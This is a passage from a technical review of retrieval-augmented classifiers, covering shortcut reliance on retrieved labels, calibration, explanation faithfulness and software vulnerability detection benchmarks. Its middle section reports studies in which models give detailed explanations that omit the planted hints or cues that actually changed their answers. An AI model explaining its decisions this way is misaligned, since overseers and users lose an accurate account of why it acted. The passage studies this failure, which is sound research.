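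That classifiers rely on the matching-record cue is therefore an inference from related results. The log datasets show that a classifier could do very well using the cue, and the safety classifiers in She et al. changed some verdicts when the prompt included harmless passages. Neither result shows that a model uses the cue. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the matching records, keep the input the same and see whether the label changed. The models in EnrichLog and TriCalRAG are also much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, which might rely on the cue less.

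### When a missing record is good evidence

Relying on a missing match is not always a shortcut. If a company enters all its orders in a register, and an invoice has an order number that isn't there, the company probably didn't order the goods. In the invoice checker, "valid" means partly that the company ordered the goods, so looking up the order is part of judging the invoice.

The more complete the register is, the more strongly a missing entry indicates that an invoice is invalid. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 invoices are invalid and that none of those 100 has an order in the register. If the register also lacks 1% of the orders behind the 900 valid invoices, 9 valid invoices will have no entry, and 92% of the invoices without one will be invalid. If it lacks 10%, 90 valid invoices will have no entry and the share falls to 53%, so rejecting every invoice without an entry would be wrong almost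 half the time.

The search must also match the exact order number. A dense retriever finds invoices that look similar, but an invoice can cite a genuine order on an unfamiliar template or a fictitious order on a familiar one. The lack of a similar invoice therefore doesn't show that nobody ordered the goods, because the retriever searches a collection of examples rather than a complete register of orders.

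The register also has to be free of false entries and current. In tests by Nyyssölä and colleagues, a detector of unfamiliar terms failed when the reference data contained faults. On the Liberty log, detectors did unusually badly when the clean reference data came only from the earliest part of the log and contained only the message text. Adding reference data from later periods, or keeping the rest of each log line, improved the results.

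BGL shows that the store doesn't have to contain every normal record. A 1% sample was enough because the machine kept producing the same types of message. The rule would fail if a software update introduced new types of routine message, because the detector would flag all of them.

If the register of orders is complete, a missing order is good evidence that an invoice is invalid. But finding an order doesn't prove that the invoice is valid, because the goods may never have arrived or the company may already have paid.

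## Why the label comes with high confidence and a plausible explanation

The invoice checker might label a duplicate invoice "valid" with 97% confidence and give as its explanation that the supplier and the amount are familiar. A model that only copied the labels of the retrieved invoices could produce the same output, though a clerk would probably take the number and the explanation as signs that the checker had examined the invoice.

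### Three kinds of confidence

The word "confidence" can refer to three different quantities:

- **Label probability:** the probability the model assigns to the token or tokens that spell its label.
- **Stated confidence:** a number the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. The model generates this number as text, so it need not equal the label probability.
- **Agreement:** the share of repeated runs on the same prompt that give the most common answer.

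Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, use agreement as one of their measures. In symbols, it is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\max_{y} n_y}{m}$$

Here $n_y$ is the number of runs that give the answer $y$, and $m$ is the total number of runs. If the checker answers "valid" in 15 of 16 runs, agreement is 0.94.

If a checker outputs only a label, agreement between runs gives almost no information beyond the label probability, because each run is a random draw from that probability. Agreement can even exaggerate the probability. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, to 0.5. With two labels, this squares the odds, so a label probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes odds of 81 to 1, and about 98.8% of runs would return that label. Agreement is more informative when the model reasons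 before it answers, because different runs can then reason differently.

### What calibration measures

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Of all the labels a classifier gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

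$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose the checker labels 80 invoices with 95% confidence and gets 76 right, or 95%. It labels another 20 with 75% confidence and gets 11 right, or 55%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04.

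A classifier can have a low ECE without judging the property. A checker that followed the earlier matching-record rule and always stated 94.5% confidence would have had an ECE of zero at first, because the rule was right that often. Once the suppliers changed their templates and accuracy fell to 37%, its ECE would have risen to 0.575, even though the checker had not changed.

Well-calibrated confidence can also be useless for finding individual mistakes. Suppose 1,000 invoices each retrieve eight valid neighbours, and 970 of them are valid. A classifier that labels all 1,000 invoices "valid" with 97% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk find the 30 invalid ones.

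### How agreeing labels raise confidence

When all eight retrieved labels agree, all three kinds of confidence can rise even if the model hasn't checked whether the company owes the money. The attention heads that copy labels, which Cho and colleagues traced, then all raise the probability of the same word. If the prompt asks the model how sure it is, it may also report high confidence because the eight precedents match. Agreement across repeated runs is a weak check, because every run sees the same eight invoices.

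Stated confidence can also be inflated because the model is rating its own answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that six open models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than they gave identical answers from a user. Presenting the answer as the user's significantly reduced the overconfidence. A checker that outputs a label and then rates it is also rating its own answer.

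The effect of unanimous labels on confidence is an inference from how the models work. The calibration studies below vary the amount or relevance of the retrieved material, but not how many of the labels agree. High confidence may also be justified, since similar invoices usually have the same label.

### Calibration with and without retrieved material

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, October 2026) is the study whose setup is closest to a retrieval-augmented classifier. It measured the calibration of label probabilities when the prompt contains labelled examples, chosen at random or by similarity to the input. Accuracy typically rose as examples were added, but the expected calibration error (ECE) changed erratically. On one dataset about when to call a software tool, ECE got worse while accuracy stayed stable. Average ECE was 0.183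 for Phi-4-mini, a small open model, with similar examples, and 0.122 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a hosted Google model, with random examples.

Dhar and colleagues also trained a small network to correct these probabilities. As a language model reads the prompt, it can predict each example's label from the examples before it. The network uses the confidence and accuracy of these predictions to estimate the chance that the final label is right. This lowered the two averages to 0.061 and 0.045, but it might not expose a shortcut. If all the retrieved invoices are valid, a model that repeats the previous label will predict nearly all of their labels correctly, and the network could assign high confidence to the final label as a result.

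Zhou and colleagues tested open models of about 7 billion parameters on factual questions, with and without retrieved passages in the prompt. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always stating 50% would score 0.25. The table shows agreement over 16 runs and the confidence the models stated when a prompt asked for one answer and its confidence together.

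| Passages in the prompt | Llama, English: stated | Llama, English: agreement | Qwen, Chinese: stated | Qwen, Chinese: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 | 0.477 | 0.250 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.441 | 0.261 |
| One supporting, nine irrelevant | 0.208 | 0.026 | 0.119 | 0.078 |
| Five supporting, five irrelevant | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.242 | 0.150 |

One supporting passage improved every score compared with no passages. Ten irrelevant passages made agreement a worse guide, especially for Llama, but improved the scores for stated confidence. Stated confidence depends heavily on how the prompt asks for it. When the prompt asked for five answers instead of one, the Chinese score was 0.173 without passages and 0.182 with one supporting passage, so the passage no longer helped.

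These gains may not carry over to a classifier, because a retrieved invoice contains the answer for a different invoice. A supporting passage contains the answer to the question itself, so the model is right more often, which also improves the Brier score. Zhou and colleagues also left refusals out of the scores, and irrelevant passages made the models refuse questions they could otherwise have answered.

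Retrieval can also make a model more confident without giving it relevant information. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from three retrieved Wikipedia passages and state their confidence. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the retriever. That alone doesn't show that retrieval caused the error, so a controlled test on two of the models started with one passage that supported the right answer and added two others. Irrelevant passages raised the average confidence. Passages that supported a wrong answer left confidence roughly unchanged, but the ECE rose by an average of 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other.

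Simply adding examples has a small and inconsistent effect on stated confidence. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested three open models with and without three worked examples. The examples slightly improved all three models' Brier scores on school mathematics (from 0.0455 to 0.0429 for Qwen3-8B, for instance) and slightly worsened them on trivia questions.

The largest improvement appears in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), where online search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. The task was somewhat different, since models had to assign scientific claims to the correct category of confidence rather than rate their own answers. The result still shows that retrieval can supply evidence that a model otherwise lacks. None of these calibration studies covers the strongest models of 2026.

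### Why an explanation can leave out the cue

The model generates its explanation from the same prompt as the label. If the explanation comes after the label, it can't have caused the label. If it comes first, a cue in the prompt can influence both. Nothing forces the model to mention the cue in either case.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for a faithful explanation, including that the conclusion must depend on the stated steps and that the explanation must include every critical factor. An explanation can fail either condition even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the checker accepts an invoice and cites its order number. The explanation fails the first condition if the checker would have accepted the invoice without an order number. It fails the second if the labels of the eight neighbours determined the checker's decision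 and the explanation leaves them out.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models justified their wrong answers in detail without mentioning the position.

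Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, mention such cues more often. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) looked only at cases where a cue had changed the model's answer and checked whether its reasoning described the cue's influence. For one cue, which closely resembles the set-up for the copying effect, they put the test question among the examples with a wrong label and warned in the prompt that some labels might be wrong. A Gemini 2.0 reasoning model described the influence of that example 49% of the time, compared with 2% for the best non-reasoning model.

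For another cue, Chua and Evans marked the right answer in every example with a black square and then put a square next to one option in the test question. Even the three reasoning models usually didn't mention following the square. They mentioned it in 17%, 25% and 35% of cases, and the best of the other models mentioned it in 3%.

More recent results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with planted hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposed answer key. When a hint changed the answer, the share of reasoning texts that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This share was only weakly related to model size. The measurement is also uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in this test but 39% in an earlier one by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference partly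 to the newer test's more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgment.

Young also found, by a rough keyword count, that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An operator who shows clerks only the final explanation may therefore be leaving out the more informative text.

Models seem especially likely to leave cues in retrieved material unmentioned. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters information about a user's views, for example on politics or ethics. The same text arrived either in the user's message or as a tool result, which is how an agent searching a store would receive records. All 15 models were less likely to say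 they were tailoring the answer when the information came from the tool. Instructing the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the difference for seven but widened it for four. The task concerned opinions rather than labels, so the rates do not apply directly to a classifier.

A model's failure to mention a cue does not prove that its explanation is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence. Planted hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar rationalisation without them by asking models to compare the same two things in reversed questions. In the answer pairs it classed as unfaithful, the models often changed the underlying facts or switched to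 a different line of argument between versions.

These tests are direct evidence that explanations can omit a cue that changed the answer. They did not include the strongest closed models of 2026, and they used questions rather than a retrieval-augmented classifier.

### A fake-review detector that cites its neighbours

One response is to make the model discuss the retrieved evidence. *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista, 2026) does this in a system that labels online reviews as fake or genuine. A small fine-tuned classifier estimates the probability that a review is fake. If the estimate is between 0.3 and 0.7, the system finds the 20 nearest reviews in a store of 768,683 labelled Yelp reviews and passes the case to Llama-3.1-8B.

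The prompt gives Llama the distance to the nearest review, the share of fakes among the 20 retrieved reviews, the text of the three nearest reviews, and the classifier's estimate. It describes retrieval as "highly supportive". It also instructs the model to mention the examples, the fake ratio and the distance in its reasoning, and to prioritise them over the classifier's result.

Kostin and colleagues then measured how many explanations referred to the retrieved evidence, and how many of the small classifier's errors the language model corrected. For comparison, they used a light prompt without the retrieved examples and figures. All results are percentages for the uncertain cases.

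| Test reviews | Cites evidence: full prompt | Cites evidence: light prompt | Errors corrected: full prompt | Errors corrected: light prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants, as in training | 100.0 | 0.5 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
| Hotels, 10% fake | 99.5 | 0.5 | 31.3 | 23.1 |
| Many kinds of product, half AI-generated | 80.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 19.3 |

The citation rate mainly shows that the model followed its instructions. In the first row, the rate rose from almost zero to 100%, but the share of corrected errors barely changed. In the other two rows, the full prompt corrected more errors, so the retrieved evidence probably influenced the labels there.

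That influence may not have involved judging the review. The share of corrected errors omits the correct labels that the language model changed to wrong ones. On the hotel reviews, the full system raised precision for fakes from 0.213 to 0.352, but recall fell from 0.614 to 0.333. Its accuracy was 85.9%, below the 90% that calling every review genuine would have achieved. A model that simply followed the fake ratio might well behave like this, because 86% of the stored reviews are genuine, so most neighbourhoods would look genuine. Kostin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether changing the small classifier's threshold would have the same effect.

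In two sample explanations, Llama's description of a review changed with the prompt. One review complained that a book was repetitive. With the light prompt, Llama called the text generic and templated and labelled it fake. With the full prompt, which reported no fakes among the 20 neighbours, it called the same text grounded and situational and correctly labelled it genuine. The neighbours were poor evidence about a book review because they came from a store of reviews of restaurants and similar businesses. Llama's description of a restaurant review changed in the same way. These changes suggest that Llama may have described each review to fit a label it had reached from the figures, though two selected examples can't establish this.

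### What a citation can show

A citation doesn't prove that the model used the cited record. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" from its training, and then looks for a document that supports the answer. The citation is correct even though the model didn't use the document to produce the answer.

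Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this by copying four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. The passage that supported the answer stayed in the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, but for only 2.9% on questions about web pages. The model would have given its original answer and citation without the planted words, so the words caused the change. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct answers, did no better overall.

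A correct answer next to a retrieved passage is similarly weak evidence. In *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models, including GPT-5 and o3. On average, 37.4% of the responses were correct even though the retrieved material was not clinically relevant by the researchers' strict standard. The models presumably answered those questions from their training.

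Even a faithful citation may not show that a classifier judged its input. Suppose the invoice checker explains that it accepted an invoice because all eight neighbours were valid, and that this was the reason. The explanation would accurately describe a shortcut. Kostin and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure, which shows that explanations cite the evidence but not that they use it correctly. Better evidence of judgment would be an explanation that names a relevant fact about the invoice itself, such as an earlier payment for the same order, together with a test showing that the label changes when that fact does.

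## A full case in software vulnerability detection

In software vulnerability detection, a classifier reads the source code of one function and labels it "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". A vulnerable function has a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as writing past the end of a memory buffer. The store holds known vulnerable functions or descriptions of how vulnerabilities arise.

Developers often fix a vulnerability by changing only a line or two, for example by adding a buffer size check. The versions of the function before and after the fix form a minimal pair, because their text is nearly the same but their correct labels are opposite. A classifier that relies on names, layout or subject matter will usually give both the same label. For the invoice checker, a similar pair would be two copies of an invoice that differ only in the order number, where only one of the numbers is in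 the company's register.

### How PrimeVul removes duplicates and builds pairs

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions from open-source projects. Earlier datasets contained many wrong labels and duplicate functions. In the widely used BigVul dataset, only about 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable actually were. Some vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training data, 12.7% of them in BigVul and 18.9% in CVEFixes. A classifier that retrieved examples from the training data could label these functions by copying their duplicates' labels.

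To remove duplicates, Ding and colleagues stripped the spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function, computed a hash (a short code that is the same for identical texts), and kept one function per hash. They also split the data by date, with the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing, and kept functions from the same code change together. They used two labelling rules. In samples they checked by hand, 86% of the "vulnerable" labels from one rule and 92% from the other were correct.

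For the paired test, they matched vulnerable functions with their patched versions and kept the pairs that share at least 80% of their text. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it labels both members correctly:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{vuln}}=1 \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_i^{\,\text{patch}}=0\right]$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, with 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "not vulnerable". The bracketed term equals 1 if both predicted labels in a pair are right and 0 otherwise.

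A classifier can fail a pair by calling both functions vulnerable, calling both harmless, or reversing the labels. Flipping a coin for each function would produce each of the four outcomes 25% of the time. A pairwise accuracy below 25% doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier is worse than a coin, however, because it may give most pairs the same label and still be right more often than not when it separates them. The share of reversed pairs helps here. If $C$ is the share of correct pairs and $R$ the share of reversed ones, ordinary accuracy on the same functions is

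$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{C-R}{2}$$

A correct pair contributes two correct labels, a pair with the same label twice contributes one, and a reversed pair contributes none. A classifier that cannot tell the two members of a pair apart will produce about as many correct pairs ($C$) as reversed pairs ($R$).

GPT-4 did poorly on this test. When Ding and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, it labelled 12.9% of pairs correctly and swapped the labels in 8.3%. In the remaining 79%, it gave both members the same label, usually "vulnerable". When they gave it two worked examples instead, it got 5.1% of pairs right.

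### Six systems and what they retrieve

*Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer et al., 2026) examines how well retrieval helps with vulnerability detection. It identifies 31 studies of retrieval-augmented detection, but only six had published enough code and documentation for others to run the system.

| System | What it retrieves | What it searches with |
|---|---|---|
| SVD-Bench | Similar labelled functions | The code |
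| Llama-VD | The six nearest labelled functions | The code |
| GRACE | One similar function | The code |
| LLM4Vuln | Three summaries of common types of weakness | A summary of what the code does |
| Vul-RAG | Causes and fixes of past vulnerabilities | The code and a summary of it |
| VulTriage | Descriptions and code examples of types of weakness | The model's guess at the vulnerability |

To select its example, GRACE finds candidates with a dense retriever, then re-ranks them by shared words and by the similarity of their syntax trees, which represent how each program's parts fit together. GRACE also gives the model the structure of the new function by describing the function's code property graph in ordinary language, according to *CGP-Tuning* (2025). This graph combines the syntax with the order in which statements run and the way data passes between them. The survey *From LLMs to LLM-based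 Agents for Software Engineering* (2024) reports that GRACE improved F1 by 28.65% over baseline models on three datasets.

### How Vul-RAG checks a function

Du, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Vul-RAG*, designed their system to compare causes and fixes instead of whole functions. It works in four steps:

1. **Build the store.** For each past vulnerability, a language model reads the vulnerable function and its patch. It writes a summary of what the function does, what causes the vulnerability and how the patch fixes it. It then replaces specific function and variable names with general descriptions.
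2. **Search.** The model summarises the new function's purpose and behaviour. The system runs three BM25 searches, one each with the code, the purpose and the behaviour, and takes ten entries from each.
3. **Combine the results.** An entry's score is the sum of one divided by its rank in each search. An entry that comes second in all three searches scores 1.5 and beats one that comes first in one search, fourth in another and is missing from the third, which scores 1.25.
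4. **Check.** The model goes through the top ten entries one at a time, asking whether the function has the stored cause and whether it has the stored fix. If it finds a cause without its fix, it labels the function vulnerable and stops. If this never happens, it labels the function not vulnerable.

One stored entry, for example, describes code that accesses shared data without proper synchronisation, and its fix is to add a lock. The system might retrieve this entry for both a vulnerable function and its patched version, but only the patched version has the lock, so the system can tell them apart even when it retrieves the same entries for both. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026), an earlier study of this system alone, also describes the checks for cause and fix as separate prompts.

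Du and colleagues tested Vul-RAG on 592 pairs of functions from the Linux kernel. With GPT-4, its pairwise accuracy was 0.21. GPT-4 scored 0.05 without retrieval and 0.01 when the prompt included similar code from the training data.

The drop from 0.05 to 0.01 is informative because both results came from the same model. Ordinary accuracy was about 0.50 in both cases, so by the formula above, GPT-4 reversed the labels in about as many pairs as it got right. It must have given both members the same label in about 90% of pairs without retrieval and about 98% with similar code. This would be expected if the retrieved code influenced the label and retrieval returned much the same code for both members of a pair.

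Vul-RAG has a different weakness. Its last step runs up to ten separate checks on a patched function, and one false alarm is enough to label the function vulnerable. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten checks would wrongly flag a patched function about 40% of the time. Vul-RAG with GPT-4 did flag about 40% of patched functions, although its errors were probably not independent.

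Du and colleagues examined all the system's errors on one type of memory flaw. For 12 of the 19 missed vulnerabilities, the store had no relevant entry. Of the 21 false alarms, 10 occurred because the system had retrieved irrelevant entries. The other 11 occurred because the developers had fixed the problem differently from the stored fix, so looking for a known fix is not quite the same as judging whether the code is safe.

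### The systems on the same test

Kaniewski and colleagues first tried to reproduce published results with open models. Their results were within about 1% of the original figures for Llama-VD and close to them for Vul-RAG. For SVD-Bench, recall on Python code differed from the published figure by 58%. LLM4Vuln depended on GPT-4.1, and its results changed substantially when Kaniewski and colleagues replaced that model, so they left LLM4Vuln out of the joint comparison.

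They then ran the other five systems on PrimeVul's pairs, using 22 open-weight models with roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters. They reported a result only if they could extract a label for at least 95% of the pairs. VulTriage met this condition with just five models, so the averages below cover those five. The last column gives the best result with any model.

| System | Mean pairwise accuracy | Mean F1 | Best pairwise accuracy |
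|---|---|---|---|
| Vul-RAG | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.22, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
| VulTriage | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.21, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
| SVD-Bench | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.12, Qwen2.5-14B |
| Llama-VD | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.15, Qwen3.5-9B |
| GRACE | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.17, QwQ-32B |

Vul-RAG's lead is fairly robust, since it also came first when each system was averaged over its own five best models. GRACE's last place depends on which models are averaged, because the five common models exclude the reasoning models that did best with it (QwQ-32B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.14 to 0.17). Averaged over its own five best models, GRACE scored 0.13, slightly ahead of SVD-Bench and VulTriage.

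The comparison doesn't show how much retrieval contributed, because it didn't include the same models without retrieval. Unlike the others, Vul-RAG also makes the model answer many small questions about each function, which might help regardless of what the store contains.

### A good F1 from one repeated answer

With Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE had an F1 of 0.67, higher than any average in the table, but a pairwise accuracy of 0.00, because it labeled almost every function vulnerable. Mistral-Small had a good F1 at chance-level accuracy in TriCalRAG for the same reason.

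Suppose a classifier does this for all 435 test pairs, or 870 functions. It finds all 435 vulnerable functions, so its recall is 1. But it also flags the 435 patched ones, so only half of the functions it flags are vulnerable, and its precision is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.67$$

A model that calls every function vulnerable has a pairwise accuracy of zero because it gets the patched member of every pair wrong. A model that calls almost every function safe also has a very low F1. With Qwen3.6-27B, GRACE scored 0.01 on both measures, which means it correctly flagged almost no vulnerable functions. Judged by F1 alone, the first model would look far better than the second, although neither could tell the two functions in a pair apart.

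This also makes the 28.65% F1 improvement reported for GRACE hard to interpret, because F1 can rise either when a system recognises vulnerabilities better or when it flags more functions.

### Testing the parts separately

A low score could mean that the system retrieved the wrong records or that the model failed to use the right ones. Kaniewski and colleagues tested these possibilities separately for Vul-RAG and LLM4Vuln.

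A retrieved record counted as relevant if it described the same type of weakness as the test function. A more lenient version also accepted closely related types. Both criteria are loose, because two flaws of the same type can have quite different causes. For Vul-RAG, the top three results included a relevant record in 66% of searches on its original Linux data but only 43% on PrimeVul. For LLM4Vuln, the figure on PrimeVul was 12%. LLM4Vuln's store was a poor fit even for its own test data, since fewer than 7% of the entries concerned a type of weakness that appeared there.

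Adding records to Vul-RAG's store didn't always improve its accuracy. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as the classifier, pairwise accuracy on the Linux data rose from 0.20 to 0.26 as the store grew from a quarter to three quarters of its full size, then fell to 0.23 with the full store. Accuracy rose to 0.36 when the same model rewrote the stored causes and fixes, but only to 0.32 with knowledge written by a larger version of the model.

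In the most revealing test, Kaniewski and colleagues built an ideal knowledge store from the test pairs themselves, so it included the actual cause and fix for each function. The top search result was then nearly always the right type of entry. Mean pairwise accuracy on PrimeVul was 0.51, up from 0.20 in the joint comparison. The size of the gain is approximate because the two averages cover different models and the ideal store covered only ten types of weakness. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B improved from 0.22 to 0.66, and Qwen3.6-27B from 0.14 to 0.73, the best result. Llama-3.2-3B reached only 0.13 with the ideal store.

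Missing knowledge therefore explains many, but not all, of the failures. Even with the right cause and fix in the prompt, the average model failed about half the pairs. Some of the remaining errors may come from Vul-RAG's procedure, because a patched function had to pass the checks against other entries as well as its own.

### VulTriage with a stronger model

*VulTriage* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o, the strongest model with a retrieval result in these studies. GPT-4o first predicts up to two kinds of vulnerability that a function might have. The system searches a public catalogue of weaknesses for these, then gives the model the matching entries, a description of the program's structure and a summary of what the code does.

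VulTriage got 147 of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs right, or 34%. It called both functions vulnerable in 207 pairs, called both harmless in 52 and reversed the labels in 29. It got about five times as many pairs right as it reversed, so GPT-4o could clearly tell many of the functions apart. With only a prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4o got 40 pairs right and reversed 29.

On a subset of 131 pairs, the full system got 55 right. This fell to 45 without the retrieved knowledge and to 42 when either the program structure or the summary was removed. Retrieval helped, though no more than the other two additions did. It also reduced the number of pairs in which GPT-4o called both functions vulnerable, from 63 to 55. Retrieval would be expected to raise this number if the model treated any retrieved description of a weakness as a sign that the function had it.

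In Kaniewski and colleagues' tests, VulTriage's performance depended heavily on the model. It scored 0.21 with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Gemma-3-27B but only 0.06 or 0.07 with the three smaller models. The other systems did not consistently do better with larger models. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind the strongest models of 2026, so its pairwise accuracy of 34% is not a good estimate of what those models could achieve.

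### The "Semantic Trap" in fine-tuned models

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, looked for shortcuts in models that use no retrieval. They found that a fine-tuned model recognises code that resembles vulnerable code without recognising the flaw, which they call the "Semantic Trap".

The researchers fine-tuned five open models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, on two datasets that contained the same vulnerable functions. The harmless functions were patched versions of the vulnerable ones in the paired dataset and unrelated functions in the unpaired dataset. Any difference in what the models learned from the two datasets should therefore come from the harmless functions. The researchers also trained each model in two ways, on labels alone or on labels with a written explanation. GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations after seeing the correct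 label and details of the vulnerability.

Qwen3-8B, trained on labels from the unpaired dataset, appeared to do well on new unpaired data, flagging 84% of vulnerable functions and 23% of unrelated harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.84. The table shows its results when Huang and colleagues tested it on the paired data. A model that recognised the flaws would have a large difference in the last column.

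| Training of Qwen3-8B | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, labels only | 97.46% | 94.38% | 3.08 |
| Unpaired, with explanations | 63.42% | 59.70% | 3.72 |
| Paired, labels only | 72.41% | 62.48% | 9.93 |
| Paired, with explanations | 49.30% | 42.95% | 6.35 |

After unpaired training on labels, the model flagged nearly every function as vulnerable. Its F1 on the paired data was still 0.73, about what it would have scored by flagging all of them. The other four models behaved the same way.

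Training on explanations, which Huang and colleagues consider a partial remedy, greatly reduced false alarms on patched code, but mostly by making the models less likely to flag any function. Across the five models trained on unpaired data, the difference in flagging rate between vulnerable and patched functions was 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points without explanations and 3.3 to 5.9 with them. Most models distinguished the two better after paired training on labels alone, though still not well.

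The researchers also edited the test functions without changing what the code does. They renamed functions and parameters, inserted comments or code that never runs, and added spaces and line breaks. These edits lowered the F1 of models trained on labels alone by 3.9 to 7.2 points. Models trained with explanations mostly lost about 1 point or less. Since none of the edits could add or remove a vulnerability, the losses are direct evidence that some of the models' answers depended on surface features.

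In a third test, Huang and colleagues measured how much each patch had changed the code, using CodeBLEU, a similarity score that combines shared wording, syntax and data flow. After paired training on labels alone, Qwen3-8B's F1 was 0.50 for the most similar pairs and 0.63 for the least similar. But the correlation between similarity and performance on individual pairs was very weak, between −0.03 and −0.07 for the five models, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. It was statistically significant mainly because there were thousands of test cases.

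Even this weak correlation isn't clear evidence of a shortcut, because small changes are harder to notice even without one. With explanations, the correlation was no longer significant, but that doesn't prove the models avoided the shortcut. As Huang and colleagues point out, those models scored so low on every group that there was little room for a correlation to appear.

### A shortcut or plain inability?

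Low pairwise accuracy shows that a classifier cannot reliably separate a vulnerable function from its patched version, but not why. The model may rely on a surface cue that both versions share, or it may attend to the changed line but fail to link it to the vulnerability. In either case, it will tend to give both versions the same label.

Some pairs may also be impossible to judge from the code provided. Ding and colleagues note that a function's safety can depend on the rest of the program, such as whether another function has already checked the input. A few of PrimeVul's labels are wrong too. Even a perfect judge of code would therefore score below 100%.

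The fine-tuned models provide the clearest evidence of a shortcut. They did well on unpaired data, failed when the harmless functions looked like the vulnerable ones, and changed some answers after edits that didn't affect whether the code was vulnerable. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut. But these models had no retrieval store, so their shortcuts came from training rather than from retrieved records.

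The evidence is less direct for the systems that retrieve labelled functions. A classifier that relied only on the retrieved records would give both members of a pair the same label whenever their records were the same. This is likely to be common, because a function and its patched version have nearly identical embeddings when raw code is embedded. The scores of 0.08 for SVD-Bench and Llama-VD are consistent with relying only on the records, but a model that ignored them and couldn't recognise the flaw might score similarly. The GPT-4 comparison is more suggestive because adding similar code made the model give both members the same label more often, though a longer prompt alone might have had that effect.

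In the test with ideal knowledge, Llama-3.2-3B separated few pairs even though it had the relevant cause and fix, which is some evidence that it lacks the ability. Removing a misleading cue from its store would therefore probably not be enough to make it a good detector. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B improved so much with the right knowledge that its earlier failures cannot all have come from an inability to read the code. Neither result establishes whether the model was following a cue in the ordinary store. Testing this would require keeping the function fixed and changing the retrieved labels, as Mishra and colleagues did with news reports. The comparison of the six systems did not include such a test.

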